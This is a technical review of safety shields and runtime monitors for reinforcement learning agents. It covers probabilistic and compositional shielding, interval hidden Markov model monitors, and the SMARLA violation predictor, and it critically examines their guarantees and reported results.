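A shield that checks actions one at a time can let the total risk exceed its limit. In their 2025 overview of shielding, Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps. At each step the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which causes a violation 10% of the time. The total risk must not exceed 10%. At the first step the shield allows B, because the agent could take A from then on and stay within the limit. If nothing goes wrong, the shield allows B at the next step for the same reason. An agent that takes B every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

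Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the relative threshold δ has the same weakness. They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within the limit for every agent and never interfere with an agent whose policy already meets the limit.

In a variation on their proof, a coin toss sends the agent down one of two roads, each with a safe lane and a fatal lane that always ends in a crash. The limit on the total risk is 50%, so a policy that takes the fatal lane on only one of the roads meets it. If the shield allows the fatal lane on both roads, an agent that always chooses it crashes every time. If the shield blocks the fatal lane on either road, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. The shield can't avoid both problems, because it can't observe what the agent would have done on the other road.

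A shield that guarantees a limit on total risk must therefore block some actions unnecessarily. One of the shields that Heck and colleagues propose starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it reviews the actions the agent tried to take and permits those that keep the risk of the worst policy it still allows within the limit. It must not do this during an episode. If it did so in the example, it would permit the fatal lane on whichever road the agent was on, and the total risk would again be 100%.

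In the paper's experiments, these shields blocked much less than other shields with the same guarantee. However, they may need a large collection of past choices to block so little, and still rely on knowing the lowest achievable risk from each state. They strengthen the guarantee but do not make large state spaces easier to handle.

### Leaving out features and dividing the model

Designers can also shrink the model before any calculation starts, as Jansen and colleagues did when they left out Pac-Man's dots. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination for a delivery drone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes how to connect such a reduced model to a running agent. The designer writes a translation function that turns each observation into a state of the reduced model, and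 the shield looks up the allowed actions for that state. The function may only need to copy the drone's coordinates, or it may have to round continuous measurements.

The guarantee holds only if the omitted features have no effect on safety. Temperature, for example, affects safety if cold weather drains the drone's battery before it can land. For an agent with a camera, the translation function would have to be a vision system, and the shield's proof doesn't cover that system's mistakes.

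Pranger and Könighofer avoid mismatches in simple grid worlds by generating the model automatically from the environment's definition. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents fell into the lava only a few times during training. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in. The software lists every state of the reduced model, which its developers say restricts it to small state spaces.

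Dividing a model is most useful when the agent can't observe its exact state. The shield must then track the set of states the agent might be in, and n states can form 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of an eight-by-eight grid with traps. The agent sees only whether it is on a trap, on the exit or on neither, and each move may take it one cell or two. The model has 65 states, which can form about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ sets.

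Carr and colleagues divide the grid into quadrants and compute a separate shield for each. Each shield also covers the cells just across its quadrant's border, so it can block a move that would end in a trap there. After the agent crosses the border, the neighbouring shield restricts its actions. Together, the quadrants must cover every state, and each must account for every state in which the agent might start there. If the agent could be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow. The researchers prove that no sequence of allowed actions can lead into a trap.

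The proof, like the worst-case shield for the drone, requires a correct list of possible moves but no probabilities. It doesn't ensure that the local shields always agree on an action. If one allows only "left" and another only "right", the agent has no allowed action.

The table compares a single shield for the full model with a set of smaller ones. For each task, it gives the largest version that a single shield could handle and the next larger version tested. The researchers stopped any calculation after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

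| Task | States in full model | Time for a single shield (seconds) | States in one part | Time for all parts (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with traps | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Same, larger | 401 | stopped | 145 | 1,605 |
| Rover that must refuel | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Same, larger | 4,609 | stopped | 1,235 | 860 |
| Escaping a faster robot | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Same, larger | 16,391 | stopped | 7,121 | 1,609 |
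| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Same, larger | 49,235 | stopped | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Carr and colleagues say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. The gain is smaller in the table, where the larger version of each task has 1.6 to 5.1 times as many states as the largest version that a single shield could handle. The researchers also solved an even larger version of the escape task, but could not give its size because the full model was too big to build.

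Unshielded agents broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average during training and 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with a single shield or divided shields never broke them. Agents with divided shields learned somewhat more slowly than those with a single shield. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for a single shield, but both groups reached 95% afterwards.

The researchers chose the divisions by hand to fit the symmetry of each task. They suggest that software could find divisions by looking for groups of states with few connections between them. Such groups may be hard to find in dense traffic, where every car affects its neighbours.

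### Learning a model with margins of error

All these shields start from a model written by hand. Skurka and colleagues, whose timings for four monitors appear in the first section, instead learn one from recorded runs. They describe the agent and its environment together as a hidden Markov model, which consists of a set of states, a probability for each move from one state to another, and the observations that each state produces. The states are hidden because the monitor receives only the observations. The model contains no actions because the agent's policy is fixed and its effect is already included in the probabilities.

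Probabilities estimated from limited data are uncertain. An interval hidden Markov model therefore stores a lower and an upper bound for each of them. It represents every ordinary model H whose probabilities lie within the bounds, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any of these models gives:

M(τ) = maximum over H of R_H(τ)

Here τ is the sequence of observations so far, and R_H(τ) is the risk according to model H. If the true probabilities lie within the bounds, the true model is one of the candidates, so the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would from the same observations. Skurka and colleagues call such a monitor cautious.

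They illustrate the calculation with three states. State 0 produces the observation "blue", and states 1 and 2 both produce "orange". State 2 is a violation. With a horizon of one step, the highest possible risk is 0.3 in state 0, 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The monitor observes blue and then orange, so the system has moved from state 0 to state 1 or 2, but these observations don't determine which.

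To put numbers on this, suppose the probability of moving from state 0 to state 2 is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability of staying in state 0 is between 0 and 0.4. Otherwise the system moves to state 1. Because the orange observation rules out staying, the risk is

P(move to state 2) / (1 − P(stay in state 0))

The lowest possible value is 0.1/1 = 0.1, and the highest is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The monitor reports 0.5, which is higher than the upper bound of 0.3 on the move itself because the observation has ruled out one of the harmless possibilities.

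The monitor can't check infinitely many models one by one, so Skurka and colleagues treat the choice of probabilities as the actions of an imaginary opponent who tries to maximize the risk. This turns the interval model into an MDP, which they solve with the unrolling method of Junges and colleagues. They prove that the calculation still takes polynomial time in the number of listed states and observations.

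### How the bounds narrow

Learning starts with bounds that rule out almost nothing, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose the recorded runs visit a state N times and move from there to a particular next state k times. The algorithm then updates both bounds with the same formula:

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

The weight n sets how many observations each old bound counts for. With n = 10, observing 30 moves in 100 visits changes the bounds to 0.28 and 0.35, while observing one move in five visits changes them only to 0.13 and 0.67. If new data contradict the old bounds, the algorithm uses a smaller n so that the new data count for more.

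Rarely visited states keep wide bounds, which makes the monitor overestimate risks there. Skurka and colleagues therefore direct further simulation towards them in a refinement loop:

1. Draw some observation sequences and calculate the lowest and highest possible risk for each.
2. Stop if the average gap between the two is below a chosen limit.
3. Otherwise, select the sequences with wide gaps and start new simulated runs from states that fit them.
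4. Update the bounds with the new runs and return to the first step.

In one version of a task where a robot must avoid another robot, refinement produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two thirds as many states. In an airport task it made little difference.

The designer must first know which states exist and which moves between them are possible. Skurka and colleagues derive these moves from background knowledge such as the laws of motion. The recorded runs must include the true states as well as the observations, and the refinement loop needs a simulator that can start from a chosen state.

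Given this knowledge, the bounds provably converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows without limit. But the proof that the monitor is cautious requires the true probabilities to lie within the bounds while the monitor is in use, and the learning procedure doesn't ensure this. The gap between the bounds shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random error in an observed frequency, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. After 10,000 visits in the example above, the bounds would be 0.0008 apart, but the observed frequency would typically be wrong by about 0.005, so the bounds would usually miss the true value by a small amount. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a learned monitor is cautious in practice.

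### Tests against monitors without a model

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on six models with 101 to 21,520 states. One is a game of snakes and ladders, and the others are versions of the robot and airport tasks that Junges and colleagues used. Because they knew the true probabilities, Skurka and colleagues could compare every monitor with the ideal one. The two monitors that use no model (regression and the neural network) received as much data as the interval method.

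On the four smaller models, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, because it tends to overestimate the risk. Its false alarm rate still stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The regression monitor was less accurate, and the neural network was far less accurate.

This comparison favours the interval method in two ways. Its designers specified which states and moves were possible, while the other two monitors used only the data. The researchers also attribute the neural network's poor results to its design, which assumes a system without randomness, so those results are weak evidence about neural monitors in general.

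The researchers also withheld some of the variables from the learner, which breaks the assumptions behind the proofs. In the snakes and ladders game, the interval monitor then underestimated some risks and, at some thresholds, missed more dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor, though regression missed far more.

Another test used a model with 15 sections that recorded runs seldom reach. A hidden Markov model with fixed probabilities, learned from the few visits to them, sometimes assigned a low risk to very dangerous sequences. The interval monitor had wide bounds in those sections and overestimated the risk, which is the safer error.

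None of the methods produced a useful monitor for the models with 10,760 and 21,520 states. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the refinement too early and that violations were too rare in the data. The largest model on which the interval method clearly worked had 2,161 states, compared with 10¹⁵ for the driving agent.

### Guarantees hold only for the model

All these guarantees apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate, and an error in a single parameter can put the real risk far above the limit. In the drone example, the model assumes that gusts disturb one move in ten. A shield with a limit of 5% therefore calculates a risk of 2.8% for cell 3A and lets the drone enter. If gusts in fact disturb three moves in ten, the risk is 21.6%, more than four times the limit.

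Bounds on the probabilities help if the true probabilities lie within them. A shield that allowed for gusts on anything from 5% to 30% of moves would have kept the drone out of 3A. But bounds don't protect the drone from something the model leaves out, such as a new crane. Similarly, the composed shields of Carr and colleagues may let the agent break the rules if the list of possible moves is wrong.

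*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that keeps updating its model during operation, using the data the agent generates. The agent learns little about an action that the shield always blocks, so it sometimes has to accept some risk and try actions outside the allowed set to improve the model. A neural network can learn a model even from camera images, but errors in its predictions carry over into any calculation based on them.

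Even a correct model can become outdated if the agent keeps learning. The hidden Markov model of Skurka and colleagues would still describe the agent's old policy, so the monitor might underestimate the risk of the new one. A shield's guarantee, by contrast, still holds when the policy changes, provided that the environment and the other agents behave as before.

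## Simulator experiments that predict violations from grouped states

Shields and learned Markov models need some description of the environment, at least a list of the possible states and moves. The monitor SMARLA (Safety Monitoring Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents) does not need one because it learns from recorded episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues run a trained agent many times, label each episode safe or unsafe, and group states with similar Q-values. A classifier then learns which groups tend to appear in unsafe episodes. While the agent is running, the classifier uses the groups visited so far to estimate whether the current episode will end in a violation.

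The method has no mathematical guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. The first version, from 2023, covered two small control tasks. The 2025 version, which Zolfagharian and colleagues published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, added the driving agent, for which the monitor did much worse.

### Grouping states by their Q-values

Treating many states as one group is called state abstraction. SMARLA puts two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group if, for every action a,

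⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and d is a bucket width that the designer chooses. Suppose an agent has two actions, with Q-values of 3.1 and 2.7 in the current state, and d is 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15.5 and 13.5, which round up to 16 and 14. The state belongs to group (16, 14), along with every state whose Q-values lie between 3.0 and 3.2 for the first action and between 2.6 and 2.8 for the second.

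A larger d gives fewer groups. With d = 1, the same state would be in group (4, 3). Doubling d divides the number of possible groups by about four for an agent with two actions and by about 32 for one with five. Most possible groups never occur, and SMARLA keeps only those that appear in its training episodes.

The method handles very large state spaces by grouping states using only their Q-values, so the computation required for grouping doesn't depend on how many variables describe a state. For example, the driving agent has five Q-values per step whether it receives 15 numbers or a camera image.

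Rounding can put nearly equal Q-values into different buckets. For example, 3.19 and 3.21 are separated, while 3.01 and 3.19 share a bucket. Grouping all states whose Q-values differ by at most 0.2 would avoid this but would produce overlapping groups, because 3.15 is within 0.2 of both 3.0 and 3.3, which differ from each other by 0.3. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2018), in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, call a grouping without this overlap transitive and show that the best grouping of a given transitive kind can be computed efficiently.

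### Grouping by best action or by transition model

Q-values are one of several possible bases for grouping states. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five and credits Li and colleagues with a unified account of them in 2006. Designers can also group states by a few safety-relevant properties chosen by hand, as in some monitors for language-model agents.

Grouping by best action puts two states together if the agent would do the same thing in both. This gives the driving agent at most five groups. A state with Q-values of 3.1 and 2.7 could share a group with one whose Q-values are 0.3 and 0.1, although the agent expects far less reward in the second state and may be close to a crash. Zolfagharian and colleagues rejected this method as too coarse.

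Grouping by transition model is much stricter. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) formally defines this kind of grouping as model-irrelevance abstraction. Two states belong together if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. States in the same group also have the same optimal Q-values, and therefore the same best action.

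Only the strictest of these groupings, by transition model, is directly linked to safety. If violations form their own group and the agent behaves the same way throughout each group, all states in a group have exactly the same risk of a violation over any horizon, because they lead to the same groups with the same probabilities at every step. Grouping by Q-values doesn't guarantee this. But grouping by transition model requires a model that SMARLA was designed to do without, and Zolfagharian and colleagues also considered it too slow for real-time use.

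Theorists have studied how much an agent loses by acting on groups instead of individual states. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if the optimal Q-values within each group differ by at most ε, the loss in total reward is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) develops bounds of this kind for four types of grouping.

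These results give SMARLA little support. With ε = 0.2 and a typical discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 4,000, but an agent that earns at most one point per step can collect at most 100 in discounted reward. The bound also concerns lost reward rather than risk, and it assumes optimal Q-values, while the monitor uses a network's estimates of them. SMARLA also uses the groups only in its monitor, and the agent still acts on individual states.

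### From visited groups to a probability

SMARLA represents an episode as a list with one entry for each group of states. An entry is 1 if the agent has visited that group and 0 if it has not. The driving agent's list has 136 entries. Almost all of them are 0 at the start of an episode, and more change to 1 as the agent enters new groups.

The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has visited group 17 and, if so, whether it has also visited group 52. The tree estimates the probability of a violation from the training episodes with the same answers. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the episodes, and each question is chosen from a random selection of groups, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest averages the trees' estimates.

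Zolfagharian and colleagues chose a random forest because it is fast enough for small onboard computers, taking a few milliseconds per verdict. It was also more accurate than two other simple classifiers they tried, a single decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method.

In one recorded episode, the car moved into the rightmost lane, which earns extra reward, and accelerated. A slower vehicle then appeared ahead. The estimate began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14, while the car was still approaching at high speed. The car then hit the vehicle.

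The estimate is the probability that the episode will end in a violation at any later time, so a driver who sees an estimate of 60% can't tell from it whether the danger is one step away or ten.

### Three rules for raising the alarm

SMARLA also calculates an interval around its estimate from the disagreement among the trees:

p ± 1.96 × σ / √m

Here p is the average of the trees' probabilities, σ is their standard deviation and m is the number of trees. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three rules for raising the alarm: when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, when the average does, or when the lower end does. They recommend using the upper end, which gives the earliest warning.

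Suppose 100 trees give an average of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The margin is 1.96 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.049, so the interval runs from 0.411 to 0.509. Only the upper-end rule raises an alarm.

With 400 trees and the same average and standard deviation, the margin halves and the upper end falls to about 0.485. No rule then raises an alarm, even though the monitor has no new data about the road. The interval shrinks to almost nothing with enough trees because it measures only how close the forest's average is to the average of unlimited trees grown from the same episodes. If those episodes contain no example of some type of crash, all the trees may give similarly low estimates, and the interval will be narrow and wrong.

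Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the actual probability of a violation has a 97.5% chance of lying below the upper end of the interval, but this doesn't follow from the formula. In practice, the upper-end rule works like a slightly lower threshold, which an engineer could set directly.

### The three simulated tasks

In Cart-Pole, a cart moves left or right along a track to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps. Only leaving the permitted stretch of track counts as a safety violation.

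In Mountain-Car, a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb the hill on the right. It loses one point per step until it reaches the top. Zolfagharian and colleagues added a danger at the left border, where the car suffers damage. If the car crosses that border, the episode ends and it loses 200 points.

The driving agent's task is Highway Driving. All three agents use deep Q-learning, and the researchers stopped training them before testing the monitor. The table describes the episodes the monitor learned from.

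| Task | State variables | Actions | Training episodes | Unsafe ones | Observed states | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 2 | 2,200 | 215 | 424,962 | 1,659 |
| Mountain-Car | 2 | 3 | 2,200 | 279 | 247,035 | 13,171 |
| Highway Driving | 15 | 5 | 4,000 | 222 | 115,730 | 136 |

The number of observed states is almost the same as the total number of steps, which for driving is 116,000 (4,000 episodes with an average of 29 steps). The agents therefore hardly ever encountered exactly the same state twice, and a monitor that memorized individual states would have been useless. Grouping states gives the monitor cases that recur, and each driving group contains about 850 observed states on average.

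However, the number of groups doesn't reflect how complex a task is. Mountain-Car has only two state variables but nearly a hundred times as many groups as Highway Driving. Dividing Mountain-Car's position and velocity into 100 intervals each would have given at most 10,000 groups, fewer than SMARLA used.

### Near-perfect results on two tasks and weaker ones on the highway

Zolfagharian and colleagues ran each agent for another 1,000 episodes to test the monitor. They let every episode continue after an alarm to see whether a violation followed. These are the results for the upper-end rule.

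| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | False alarm rate | Average step of alarm | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 1.2% | 41 | 104.5 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 0.2% | 21 | 74.2 steps |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4.9% | 4 | 3.1 steps |

In Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, the monitor caught every violation with few false alarms, and the shortest lead times were 67 and 57 steps, respectively. In the highway task, it missed 19 of 59 collisions. Its lead time there averaged 3.1 steps, with a minimum of one. At one decision per second, the average would give a driver or an emergency brake about three seconds to react.

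The share of collisions caught is also uncertain because there were only 59. The observed rate is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 78%. Zolfagharian and colleagues tested one trained agent per task, so the results don't show how much the monitor's accuracy varies between agents.

The choice of alarm rule mattered most in Cart-Pole. Using the average instead of the upper end reduced false alarms from 11 to 2 and the average lead time from 104.5 to 96.5 steps. Using the lower end eliminated false alarms and reduced the average lead time to 83.4 steps. On the highway, false alarms fell only from 46 to 40 with the average and to 38 with the lower end.

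In any single episode, the lower end can't reach the threshold before the upper end does. Yet on the highway, the lower-end rule raises alarms at step 3.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for the upper-end rule. This is probably because the lower-end rule misses some of the collisions that the upper-end rule catches late, and its average excludes them.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also report when the monitor's accuracy stops improving and how much of the episode then remains before the violation. For the highway, they give step 15, with 48% of the steps remaining. That percentage matches the average length of all episodes, 29 steps, but the collisions the monitor caught happened around step 7, based on the average alarm step plus the average lead time. Many of them were already over by step 15. The lead times in the table don't have this problem, because the researchers measured them from each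 alarm to the violation that followed.

### What share of the highway alarms were true

A driver needs to know how likely an alarm is to be true. With the upper-end rule and a threshold of 50%, the monitor caught 40 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, which would make 40 of its 86 alarms true, or about 47%.

But these two counts don't fit the reported accuracy of 97%. The 19 missed collisions and 46 false alarms add up to 65 errors in 1,000 episodes, while 97% accuracy would mean only about 30. If 19 of those 30 errors are missed collisions, only about 11 can be false alarms.

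The researchers probably counted in two different ways. The monitor's estimate can rise above 50% and fall again, so an episode may contain an alarm even though the monitor's last verdict is "safe". The 40 caught collisions and the 97% accuracy seem to be based on last verdicts, while the 46 false alarms seem to include alarms at any point in an episode. The reported F1-score of 85% supports this. The F1-score combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are true, and here it is averaged with the same measure for safe episodes. It would be about 86% with 11 false alarms, but only 76% with 46.

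If this explanation is right, about 40 of the 51 last verdicts of "unsafe" (78%) were correct. Between 40 and 59 of the collisions had an alarm at some point, so between 47% and 56% of first alarms were true. A driver or safety mechanism that made an emergency stop at the first alarm, without waiting for the last verdict, would have stopped unnecessarily about half the time.

The share of alarms that are true would be far lower for a safer driving agent than for this one, which crashed in 5.9% of the test episodes. If an agent crashed once in 1,000 episodes and the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, then over 100,000 episodes the monitor would catch about 68 of 100 collisions and raise nearly 4,900 false alarms. Only about 1.4% of its alarms would be true.

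### Counting visits to each group

To improve the highway results, Zolfagharian and colleagues replaced the ones and zeros with the number of visits to each group. The F1-score at step 20 rose to 92%, and the average lead time rose from 3.1 to 4.0 steps. False alarms also rose, from 46 to 67. The improvement suggests that SMARLA's way of describing episodes contributed to the weaker highway results, although the researchers had written that those results were not related to SMARLA.

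Some of the gain may come from episode length rather than from recognizing danger. The forest trains on complete episodes, and every safe driving episode lasts 30 steps, while most unsafe ones end sooner. The visit counts add up to the episode's length, so the forest can learn that short episodes are unsafe. This pattern may mislead the monitor at run time, because every episode starts out short.

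The researchers' own results with very large buckets (d of 0.9 or more) fit this explanation. The forest classified complete episodes accurately, but in use it gave a high risk at the start of every episode and lowered it as a safe episode went on. With so few groups, the counts contain little information besides episode length. Zolfagharian and colleagues rejected these widths because the alarm would have sounded immediately. They used d = 0.4 instead, which may reduce the problem without removing it. Training the forest on partial episodes of equal length would be one way to check.

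### Choosing the bucket width

The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on d. If d is too large, dangerous and harmless states fall into the same groups. If it is too small, there are so many groups that each appears in only a few training episodes, so the forest has little data to learn from.

| Task | Range of d with the best accuracy | Chosen d |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Mountain-Car | 0.5 to 1,000 | 5 |
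| Highway Driving, visited or not | 0.06 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Highway Driving, visit counts | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 |

No single value suits every agent, because the size of the Q-values depends on the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the Q-values by ten as well and require a d ten times larger. Zolfagharian and colleagues recommend a search in two stages:

1. Try widths that give between several hundred and about 100,000 groups. Train a forest for each on 70% of the recorded episodes, test it on the other 30%, and narrow the range around the best results.
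2. Run the monitors that remain step by step through episodes, and choose the width that gives accurate predictions earliest.

An engineer who follows this procedure needs a new set of episodes for the final test, because testing on the episodes used to choose d would overstate the monitor's accuracy. The search also takes time, and all the experiments took about four weeks on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

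The range reported for Mountain-Car is surprising because the agent can lose at most about 400 points in an episode. Accurate Q-values would therefore all fall into one bucket of width 1,000, and the monitor could not use them to tell states apart. If the reported range is correct, some of the network's Q-values must have been far outside what the agent could earn or lose. The monitor can still use such values if they follow a regular pattern. But Zolfagharian and colleagues justify using Q-values on the grounds that they estimate future reward, and these values would not be good estimates of it.

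### Equal Q-values with unequal risk

Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that if an agent has learned the same Q-values for two states, it perceives them as identical, so a monitor can treat them as similar. But a Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, so states with the same Q-values can carry different risks. Suppose a car in slow traffic is certain to earn five more points, while a car weaving through fast traffic has a 90% chance of earning six and a 10% chance of crashing and losing four. The second car's expected total is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5, the same as the slow car's. If the Q-values of the other actions match too, SMARLA groups the two states together, even though the risk of a crash is zero in the first and 10% in the second.

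The groups visited earlier in the episode may help distinguish the two cars, since only one has been driving fast. They help less when the reward does not depend on the safety rule. For example, if engineers add a minimum-distance rule after training, the Q-values contain information about it only by coincidence.

The three tasks avoid most of this difficulty because in each one a violation ends the episode and reduces the agent's reward. The driving agent's rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, ordinary driving earns at least 0.95 per step at any speed and in any lane, while a collision earns almost nothing. The Q-values then mainly reflect how long the car is likely to keep driving, which is close to what a monitor has to predict.

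In Cart-Pole, the monitor could succeed by predicting that an episode would end early, because nearly every episode that did so was a violation. An episode ends early if the cart leaves the track or the pole falls. Only the first is a violation, but the agent seldom dropped the pole. Episodes averaged 193 steps overall and about 146 when unsafe, so safe ones must have averaged about 198 of the possible 200. The test could have been harder if the pole had fallen more often, because the reward stops in both cases and so doesn't distinguish them.

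### Lost order and unfamiliar groups

The list of visited groups doesn't record their order. A car that approaches a lorry fast and then brakes may produce the same list as one that brakes and then approaches the lorry fast, though the second is in more danger. Once the agent visits a group, that group's entry also stays at 1 for the rest of the episode, even after the danger has passed. The estimate can still fall if the agent then visits groups that are typical of safe episodes, as happened in a Cart-Pole episode in which the cart quickly recovered a leaning pole. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that future work use the sequence of groups.

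The monitor may also encounter a group that never appeared in its training episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe two responses, stopping the agent or ignoring the new group. They chose to ignore new groups because these were rare in their tests and the remaining groups were enough for correct predictions. That is reasonable when the test episodes resemble the training episodes. In an unfamiliar situation, though, most groups could be new, so the list would stay nearly empty and the forest would base its estimate on the lack of familiar groups. An engineer could add a separate alarm for episodes with many unfamiliar groups.

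### Small tasks and missing comparisons

Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car are also unusually predictable. In their standard versions, only the starting position is random, and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the starting position determines the whole episode. The true risk is therefore either 0 or 1 from the first step, and running the simulator ahead would show which. This makes early prediction much easier than on a real road. The monitor did worst on Highway Driving, which is more realistic because other vehicles affect what happens and the agent sees only those within range.

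Zolfagharian and colleagues left out other types of monitor because these need a model of the environment, access to the network's internals, or images as input. They argue that a monitor using the state variables directly would need larger and more complex data. This seems doubtful for Mountain-Car, which has two state variables and 13,171 groups. A forest given the state variables or the ungrouped Q-values would have shown how much the grouping contributes.

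Engineers who need more examples of violations can search for them instead of waiting for them to occur. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) describes a companion method, STARLA, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for failing episodes. STARLA found significantly more of them than random testing did with the same budget. Engineers could train a monitor on these episodes, but violations would then be more common in its training data than in normal use, and its risk estimates would be too high without a correction.

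Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of SMARLA or a direct comparison of it with another monitor. *ReAP*, from October 2026, compares its own monitor with six others on real robots, but not with SMARLA. SMARLA would have needed changes to be included, because the robot's policy produces continuous movements and no Q-values.

SMARLA requires a short list of actions with a Q-value for each. Zolfagharian and colleagues point to methods that divide continuous actions into steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A robot arm with six joints and ten settings per joint has a million possible actions. Some agents with continuous actions have a second network that estimates the Q-value of any action. A designer could group states by this network's estimates for a few sample actions, but no published version of SMARLA seems to do this.

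The policies in all three tasks were fixed, so the tests provide no evidence about agents that keep learning. When an agent keeps learning, its Q-values change, which moves the same states into different groups.

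## Experiments with images and learned world models

When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, there are often no Q-values for a monitor to read, and nobody can write down exactly how sweets slide around inside a soft bag. But a designer can record the arm at work and train a neural network on the recordings to predict how the scene changes when the robot acts. A monitor can then use these predictions to estimate whether a violation is coming.

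Researchers have built two kinds of monitor based on this idea. One simulates many possible futures and counts how many contain a violation. The other learns to assign each situation a value that indicates whether the robot can still avoid failure. Both depend on a learned model that may be wrong, so the evidence for them comes mainly from experiments.

### From images to latent states

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers. A world model compresses such images and predicts how the scene will change. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the two main parts of such a model. The encoder combines the newest image with the model's previous prediction and produces a latent state, a compressed description of the scene. It uses the previous prediction because a single image doesn't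 show how fast things are moving. The transition model takes the latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state.

In one of their experiments, the latent state had 544 numbers, about a ninetieth as many as the image but still far too many for a table of risks. In another, part of the latent state consisted of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives about 10⁴⁸ combinations. The monitors in this section therefore use neural networks that can estimate the risk for any latent state.

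The world model learns from recorded sequences of images and actions. In Dreamer, the design behind several of the experiments below, a decoder turns each latent state back into an image, and training reduces the difference between this image and the real one. Training also brings each predicted latent state closer to the one the encoder produces after receiving the next image. DINO-WM instead uses an encoder already trained on a large collection of other images, and trains only the transition model.

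To add a safety rule, the designer labels some images as safe or unsafe and trains a small classifier on their latent states, without having to define danger formally. A monitor can then check for spills and toppled objects, which people easily recognize but find very hard to express as a formula.

### Simulating futures and counting violations

Online shielding calculates exact risks on a model that the designer supplies. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, replaced the supplied model with a world model and the exact calculation with random sampling. They built on an earlier method called latent shielding, and gave their own method a fuller theory in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The shield follows these steps at each decision:

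1. The encoder produces the current latent state, and the agent's policy proposes an action.
2. The world model simulates 512 futures of 15 steps that begin with this action. The policy chooses the actions that follow.
3. Another network estimates whether each simulated state breaks a safety rule.
4. If enough futures are free of violations, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise a backup policy, which the researchers train only to avoid violations, chooses a different one.

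The futures differ because the policy and the world model are both partly random. They stop after 15 steps because the model's errors build up when it runs on its own predictions. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play, by training two "safety critics". These networks estimate the cost of violations that would follow the last simulated state, and the shield uses the lower estimate.

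Each critic estimates an average over what might happen next, which can hide a serious risk. With the discount factor of 0.999 in the first version, a future counts as a violation only if its estimated cost reaches about 97% of the cost of one immediate violation. Suppose every simulated future ends in a state from which a violation follows half the time. An accurate critic would estimate at most half the cost of an immediate violation, so the shield would count no violations.

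### Why 738 futures are enough

Let p be the true probability of a violation within the horizon, and p̂ the share of m simulated futures that contain one. If the simulator were perfect and the futures independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, would give

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

The right-hand side limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by ε or more. Setting it equal to δ and solving for m gives

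m = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

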